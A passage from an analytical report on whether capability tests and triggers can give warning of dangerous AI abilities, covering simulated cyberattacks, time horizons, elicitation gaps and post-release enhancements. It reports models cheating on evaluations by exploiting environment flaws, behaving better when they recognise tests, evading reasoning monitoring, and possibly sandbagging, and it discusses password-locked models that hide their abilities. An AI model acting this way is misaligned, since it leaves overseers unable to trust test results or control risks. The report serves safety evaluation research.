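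The random timing may be partly predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for changes inside small models that precede an ability, and claims to predict when it will appear in each training run. To check for false alarms, Howe built 33 runs in which the model had no way to gain the ability. A simple warning sign raised a false alarm in all ten such runs of one experiment, but a stricter rule that combined several signs raised none. In three families of published models, the sign also appeared before the ability. Such a warning would be very valuable because a trigger could fire while the test score was still flat. But the evidence so far comes from one author's work on small models and simple abilities, and nobody has shown that similar signs precede the ability to give weapons advice or to hack.

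Researchers have narrowed their disagreement about whether abilities appear abruptly, but they have not resolved it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and that it is not yet clear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

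Much of the evidence for truly abrupt learning concerns narrow skills, often in small models. A dangerous ability such as running a cyberattack requires many of these skills, and if they arrive at different times, the combined ability should grow more gradually than each skill does. It can still appear abruptly when a single missing skill blocks it, as in the attack with 29 easy steps.

### Evidence from simulated cyberattacks

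Hacking is a dangerous ability with public step-by-step test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones to give models credit for partial progress.

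AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10.

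No model before Mythos Preview completed a full attack, but the best earlier one got halfway through the steps. In this case, someone who counted steps instead of only complete attacks would have had reason to expect a full attack within the next few models.

These figures also provide a rough check on the calculation above. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete all 32 in about one attempt in five, and a model that averaged 22 would do so in almost half. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had lower completion rates than this. Some of the later steps are probably harder than the rest, but ten attempts per model are too few to rule out bad luck.

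The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warns that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release.

AISI then built harder ranges, and the hardest showed a much more abrupt jump between models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to take over the Windows systems in the company's research network by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

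Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several important limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's main protections, and no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack. A badly configured router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could break into a well-defended company. Still, the change from a model that always failed to successors that always succeeded is striking.

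The number of completed runs doesn't show why the score jumped. Sol may have completed most of the steps each time and failed near the end, in which case skill rose less than the score did. The gap between the two generations of model might also have been very large. A third possibility, for which there is some evidence, is that Sol lacked a necessary skill. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, and AISI said it had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. If the range required this kind of original research and Sol couldn't do it, being good at the other steps would have made little difference.

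The two ranges together support the case for triggers more than Zero Energy does alone. Under a policy with Zero Energy as its only trigger, results would have gone from no successes to complete success in one generation. Adding The Last Ones as an earlier trigger would have raised the first alarm in April, almost eight months before AISI published the Zero Energy result. A series of increasingly difficult tests can give warning even if models pass each one abruptly.

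However, testers have to build harder tests before models can pass the existing ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI said it "was solved the first time we used it". If the next test takes as long to build, a model could become a full grade more dangerous before testers can measure the change.

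### Progress that speeds up

AISI also tracks the pace of progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses an 80% success rate on a set of hacking tasks and limits how much text a model may process on each, so that results stay comparable over time. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

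In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. From METR's data on software engineering tasks, AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

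A shorter doubling time can remove more than a year of warning, even if no single model makes a sudden leap. Going from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks requires almost five doublings. That takes about 39 months at the rate AISI estimated in November, and about 23 months at the rate it estimated in February.

Misjudging a smooth trend can also produce a surprise. If someone planned for horizons to double in eight months, but the actual doubling time was 4.7 months, horizons would more than triple in that period. This error would use up the safety margin just as a sudden leap would.

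These estimates are uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them, so the suite can barely measure how far those models have got. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. But in its post on the trend, AISI said it was unclear whether the two later models were an isolated break from it or the start of a faster trend.

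By December it sounded more worried. The Jakarta Post reported that it called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. The Zero Energy results are consistent with that, but success on a few ranges isn't enough to estimate a new doubling time, and a lack of evidence for a slowdown is weak support for a forecast.

AISI measures the faster trend from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing suggests that a new training method can speed up progress across many models at once, but it doesn't prove that this method caused the faster trend.

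AI that does AI research could also speed up progress, and the effect might compound. A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements. The next model then arrives sooner and is a better researcher, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Suppose ability now doubles in four months and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Five doublings would then take about 12 months instead of 20. Ability would still only double each time, and a graph of ability against the number of models might look ordinary.

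Whether this happens depends partly on how much of the work AI can take over. If models did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. If models did nine-tenths, it could go ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips and time to run, so researchers who write code faster may just spend longer waiting for results. Further improvements may also get harder to find. AI could therefore write a much larger share of code while progress sped up only a little. But the last few bottlenecks matter most, and if AI removed them, progress could speed up quickly after a long period in which automation had seemed to make little difference.

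The most direct sign of this would be a shorter doubling time, but researchers need several new models to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. By then, the faster growth has already shortened the warning time. This is a reason to have a separate trigger for the ability to automate research, as METR suggested in 2023, and to set its threshold low.

If research sped up, Anthropic's tests tied to effective compute would happen sooner, but its quarterly tests would not, so models would improve more between quarterly tests. Safety reviews, board meetings and treaty talks would probably take about as long as they do now, so models would also improve more during those.

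## What tests for dangerous abilities miss

Even if an ability grows gradually, a low trigger gives no warning if testers don't notice that a model has reached it. A model can score far below its actual ability because of how testers run a test.

### How testers measure an ability

Testers first choose tasks that represent a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated network. They connect the model to scaffolding that passes on its commands and returns the results. They decide what tools it gets, how many tokens it may process, and how many attempts it has. Sometimes they fine-tune it for the task first, or use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Then they count the successes and compare the score with the threshold for a halt.

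Any of these choices can lower the score. A success normally shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or remembered the answer, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task under those conditions. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 straight failures, and a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

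A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. When Claude Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial machinery, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through to reach the machinery. AISI therefore warned that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

We can't say what a test missed without defining what the model could have done. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability itself doesn't count, so a tester can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't paste in a French–English dictionary. This definition suits a public product, whose customers can only write prompts.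 Someone who steals the weights can also fine-tune the model, so the same test may miss more of what a thief could get it to do.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test reveals and what the best methods available at the time would have revealed. If testers in March allow a model 2 million tokens when they could have allowed 50 million, the gap includes whatever the larger budget would have revealed. If somebody invents better scaffolding in June, the gain from it counts as a later enhancement, which the next section covers. Testers can close the elicitation gap with more money and effort, but in March they could have done nothing about scaffolding that didn't exist yet.

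### Recovering a hidden ability by fine-tuning

How much tests miss is hard to measure because nobody knows a model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to do well on a task only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could see how much their methods had missed.

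The tasks were writing code, solving mathematical problems, finding mistakes in code and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject usually recovered performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

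Poor examples worked much less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers written by a weaker model, performance often stayed far below its level with the password, and adding more of these answers didn't help. They said this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because the company had fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a right answer can let the model try many times and train it on its successes. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it seldom produced a right answer to learn from.

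These results support Hubinger's view that fine-tuning can reveal what a model can do, but only for abilities that people can demonstrate or that the model sometimes shows by itself. The most worrying abilities may not meet either condition. If a model designs attacks better than any human expert, nobody can write the examples needed for fine-tuning. For biological weapons, testers can't safely build a design to see if it works.

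Fine-tuning on examples from a subject the researchers had never locked also did little to unlock the others. If the same is true of real models, fine-tuning on a harmless substitute for a dangerous skill might not reveal that skill.

The experiments used models of about seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and a password is an unusually simple way to hide an ability. In a separate experiment, very small models trained with a password from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. The researchers warned that real models might hide abilities in more complicated ways, and might try too few approaches for training to reward the successful ones. They also left out tools and scaffolding, so even perfect recovery would not show how much those add.

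### The token budget

Testers used to lose little by stopping a model early, because most models got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that this changed for hacking around November 2025. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

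Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. At that rate, a little over five points per doubling, it would reach about 35% with 100 million. Runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but testers have to pay it for every task and every repeat.

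AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated from tests with the smaller budget that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold difference, or nearly three doublings, amounts to about 13 months of progress.

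So a team that tested only at the smaller budget could think it had a year's margin when it had none. AISI knew the budget was low but kept the cap because, without it, models succeed so often on these tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The capped figure would make a poor trigger unless somebody also worked out what the same model could do for an attacker who paid for more tokens.

Testers also can't measure the gap once and add the same allowance to every later result, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The longest tasks also need the most tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the tasks that would show how capable a model has become. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens,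 and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million.

Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, and METR's results suggest that some software tasks may not benefit either. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A test with a small budget may therefore underestimate a model's hacking ability more than its ability to advise on growing a pathogen, though healthcare questions are only a rough guide to pathogen questions.

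### Two scores for one model

Scaffolding can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on these games in September 2026 was 62.7% with the organisation's standard scaffolding, or "harness", and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed.

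| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of dropping parts of them. Astra did better with these features and no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

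OpenAI had already studied the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, along with the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Sol could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

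OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The difference was therefore an elicitation gap in the strict sense, because customers had the better method.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and will now publish both results. That makes sense for ranking models, but the higher score is the relevant one for a safety trigger, because an attacker has no reason to use a deliberately plain set-up. Developers may also investigate a low score less thoroughly when it comes from a safety test. OpenAI investigated because it was puzzled by a low score on a well-known benchmark, but a company that wants to release a model has reason to welcome a low score on a weapons test.

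Testers who switch harnesses between models can also create a false jump in scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for one generation.

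### When models outgrow the test

When a test has any of these errors, a better test could find more abilities. But sometimes even a well-run test can't measure how capable a model is, because the model can already do nearly everything on it.

METR usually reports time horizons at a 50% success rate, the measure it proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To estimate one, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. In 2026, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so one or two lucky successes could change the estimate a lot.

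GPT-5.6 Sol made matters worse by cheating. It exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffolding, and on one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends on how testers score such attempts, as METR (2026) reports:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
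| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheated attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overstates that ability if it couldn't. Leaving out cheated attempts removed all the data for several long tasks METR most needed, which is why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

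Suppose a company had promised to halt at a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. The same runs would not trigger the halt under the first scoring rule but would under the other two. The company could and should choose the scoring rule in advance, but it still couldn't use the test to distinguish a model just below the trigger from one far above it. The promise therefore means little until the company also says what it will do when it can't tell whether a model has passed 40 hours.

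METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, and so did not reach the level at which OpenAI's policy treats AI self-improvement as a critical risk. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence for it. A trigger has to catch a model that breaks from the trend, and the trend alone can't show whether Sol does.

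METR has since built a harder test with much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If so, METR can now measure longer horizons than before, but because horizons are doubling every few months, it will soon need even longer tasks. Timing a skilled person on a task also takes longer each time.

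Tests can also make models look more useful than they are. METR's new set includes work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

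Testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so their tests leave out much of what makes real work hard. Naam makes this point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, as part of an argument from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

If Naam is right, a trigger for automated AI research that relies on such tests would go off too early. But it would be rash to expect that error to offset a weak test. The overstatement applies to messy work without clear feedback, whereas a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. For hacking, the overstatement could therefore be much smaller than the ability a weak test misses.

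### Models that recognise a test

A test of ability also assumes that the model is trying, which is harder to rely on now that models often recognise tests. At Anthropic, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge then scores how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the share of transcripts that scored high: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that the company says little about whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

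Two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models heed warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test than in the real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

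The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. So knowing that a model recognised a test isn't enough to determine which way to correct its score. The researchers cautioned that they had matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

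A model that knows it is being tested can also behave better just for the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

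All these measurements concern conduct, whereas a capability trigger would fail if a model recognised a test of a dangerous ability and deliberately did badly. None of the figures shows that this has happened, and a model that behaves better when tested may not also hide its abilities. But testers can no longer assume that a model is trying its best. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and some of its scores on biological tests fell slightly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi discusses those tests and worries about deliberate underperformance, but admits that this is more a general worry than a reaction to the scores.

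### What more careful testing can correct

Defenders of triggers know about most of these errors, and their simplest answer is to test harder, with bigger budgets, the best available scaffolding and fine-tuning on good examples. AISI now runs models at several budgets to see whether the score has stopped rising. If it hasn't, the result is only a lower bound. This check would have caught the shortfall in AISI's capped hacking scores, and trying the settings that customers already use would have caught the one on ARC-AGI-3. Neither step would reveal an ability that testers could elicit only with examples nobody can write.

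Outside evaluators help counter a developer's temptation to stop looking once a score is reassuringly low. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its assessment of GPT-5, in which METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. This helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes instead of relying on its central estimate of 162 minutes. A cautious company could compare the top of that range with its trigger.

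Outside evaluators, however, see only what the company provides. OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model without some of its restrictions, but OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as robust oversight. A test with too few hard tasks to measure a model's full ability also has the same limit when an outside evaluator runs it.

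If testers know how much a test understates a model's ability, they can compensate by lowering the threshold. If AISI's capped tests understate the horizon sevenfold, a company worried about 14-hour attacks can set its threshold at two hours on the capped test. Somebody has to repeat the comparison with larger budgets as models change, because the factor grows. Lowering the threshold works badly if the size of the gap is unknown, and it can't help if the test has become too easy, because models passed any lower threshold long ago.

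The remaining option is to treat "cannot rule out" as a pass. If the company can't show that a model lacks the dangerous ability, it responds as though the model had it. With a 40-hour trigger, Sol's results would have counted as a pass, since two of the three estimates were above 40 hours and METR trusted none of them. This is the best answer to the ceiling problem, because when a test becomes too easy, the company responds instead of being falsely reassured. However, the rule will also impose halts or extra safeguards on some harmless models, and on more of them as tests fall behind. A company could avoid many of these false alarms by building harder tests in time, so the rule also gives it a reason to fund them.

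The rule depends on testers knowing when they are uncertain. If a model fails every task because it lacks a tool or isn't trying, its score can look both low and precise, and testers will think they have ruled the ability out. Testers can check for this by reading the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded that kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. They can also fine-tune the model, which worked on the password-locked models when the examples were good. Neither check has yet been shown to work on a leading model that was deliberately holding back.

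## How models improve after they have been assessed

A test result shows what testers could get a model to do at the time. Suppose a company tests a model in March, finds that it can't guide an amateur through making a weapon, and puts it on sale. By September, people have found better ways to use the model, and it may be able to give that guidance, even though nobody has repeated the main training run.

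Developers can fine-tune a finished model on better examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Customers can connect the model to a web browser or to laboratory equipment, write better scaffolding, pay for more computing time on each problem, or combine its answers with those of other models. The customers' steps don't change the weights, so a company that retests only after changing the weights will miss the effects of those steps.

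### Improvements expressed as training computation

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it like this:

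1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and add the enhancement.
2. Record the new score.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score.

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is C′ / C, where C is the computation used to train the improved model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does as well without the improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that took five times as much computation to train, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

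Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other researchers' papers. In one of their examples, researchers working with GPT-3 models on mathematical word problems fine-tuned a copy of the model as a "verifier", which judges whether a solution is likely to be right. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters beat a model of 175 billion parameters without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so adding the verifier helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training computation, but each answer then took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

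That comparison gives only a lower limit. For a later improvement, in which people checked every step of the solutions used to train the verifier, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain itself. The improvement added about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times as much training computation had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, the gain is

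200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Their other estimates vary widely:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | from 1 (no gain) to over 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
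| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | about 200 times |

Most of the enhancements improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original computation and sometimes less than 0.01%. The computation behind GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, excluding staff and data.

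Anthropic's 2023 policy left a factor of only 1.5 for everything apart from growth between tests, so a single new enhancement worth a factor of 5 would exceed that part of the margin. But competent testers would already have used most of the enhancements in this list, because researchers had published them, so only enhancements discovered after the test count against the 1.5.

Some of the estimates are also too high. A gain can look enormous when extra training hardly improves scores on the test, and one calculation for a mathematics benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues found some of these numbers implausible, and their estimates for step-by-step reasoning shrank when they used newer models. They also suspect that enhancements overlap, so that two gains of 5 on the same task combine to less than 25. But larger models often benefit more from an enhancement. And if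 a model can't do a task without a tool, such as operating laboratory equipment, no amount of training computation can replace the tool.

### How much a competent developer leaves undone

The safety margin depends mainly on how much a model can still improve after its developer has fine-tuned it well. METR (2024) tried to measure this with GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service.

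Before OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4, the model succeeded about 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. The version released in June 2023 succeeded about 30% of the time in the same scaffold, an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step while a second model chose the best. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two popular public scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one.

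METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a competently fine-tuned model dramatically more capable. This supports the use of capability triggers, because it suggests that testers who wait for the fine-tuned version will have seen most of what the model can do. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered a single method, and it thought full access to the weights might allow much larger gains.

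A larger gain came later that year, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. On a test of difficult science questions, reasoning training improved results about as much as a 9-fold increase in training computation would have. Across several tests and models, Epoch AI's central estimate was about 10-fold, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the computation. Epoch AI estimated from data on two Claude models that about half the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking that the training made useful.

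These estimates are rough because companies don't say which model each new one is built on, and Epoch AI had few models to compare. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. But even half the central estimate, on a logarithmic scale, is roughly a threefold gain, twice the factor of 1.5 that Anthropic's figures left.

The reasoning result and METR's result are compatible. METR worked outside the company and tried known techniques, while OpenAI had the model's weights and found a new technique. Months of small gains from better scaffolding therefore don't show that the next technique will also bring only a small gain.

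More recent evidence on scaffolding is similarly mixed. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models did no better than METR's general ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

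OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3, but they fixed a severe handicap in the standard harness. METR's scaffolds may have had no comparable handicap to fix. How much a new scaffold adds depends heavily on how bad the old one was, so testers can reduce later surprises by starting with a good one.

Testers can't always avoid scaffolding by training the model to do the same work unaided. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce, without the scaffold, what a model of the same size had done with it. The trained models performed worse than the scaffolded ones, though using larger trained models, longer reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The researchers also proved, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that a scaffold that carries out a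 search can solve problems that a model giving short answers can't. A test without the scaffold could miss such an ability, however well testers fine-tuned the model.

### Outsiders and combined models

People outside the leading AI companies have substantially raised the scores of those companies' models. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% with software that had the model check and refine its answers. ARC Prize verified the 54% score and put the cost at $30 per puzzle. The best verified score for a commercial model at the time was 37.6%.

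*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built with help from AI. The system requests up to 29 solutions to each puzzle: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3, and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some requests present the puzzle as text, others present it as a picture, and others ask for a program that would solve it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the solutions and the reasoning behind them together, and pick the two most likely to be right.

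| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored barely higher, so spending more wasn't enough. Land got the improvement by asking the models in different ways and choosing well among their answers. On the hardest puzzles, most solutions were often wrong in the same way, and in Land's own run on the public puzzles, the judges found seven more right answers than a majority vote would have. The official result may understate the system's ability, because the test setup didn't let the models run and correct their programs.

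He had developed the method on earlier models over several months, then assembled the final version with the new models in December 2025 and submitted it on the 15th. An enhancement built for older models can therefore improve a new one almost immediately. OpenAI's testers couldn't have used his unpublished system, but they could have tried something similar.

Single models released after Land submitted his system came closer to its performance at a fraction of the cost. For tasks like these, the system gave people an ability somewhat earlier than a single model did. A company that sets its margin in months could also measure an enhancement in months, by how much sooner it makes an ability available.

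The gain on these puzzles may not carry over to other work, such as building weapons. Poetiq later claimed 75% with GPT-5.2, but The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's objection that Poetiq's approach was specific to these puzzles. Land's system also depends on judges that can recognise a good answer, so it would probably help more with hacking than with growing a pathogen, as would larger token budgets.

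Triggers may also fail when a user combines models. Each company tests its own model and promises to act if that model becomes dangerous, but three models that are each below the danger level might pass it together. If one company then withdrew its model, the user could carry on with the other two. Nobody has shown models gaining a dangerous ability in combination, but none of the promises described so far makes any company responsible for testing for it.

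### Closed, released and stolen weights

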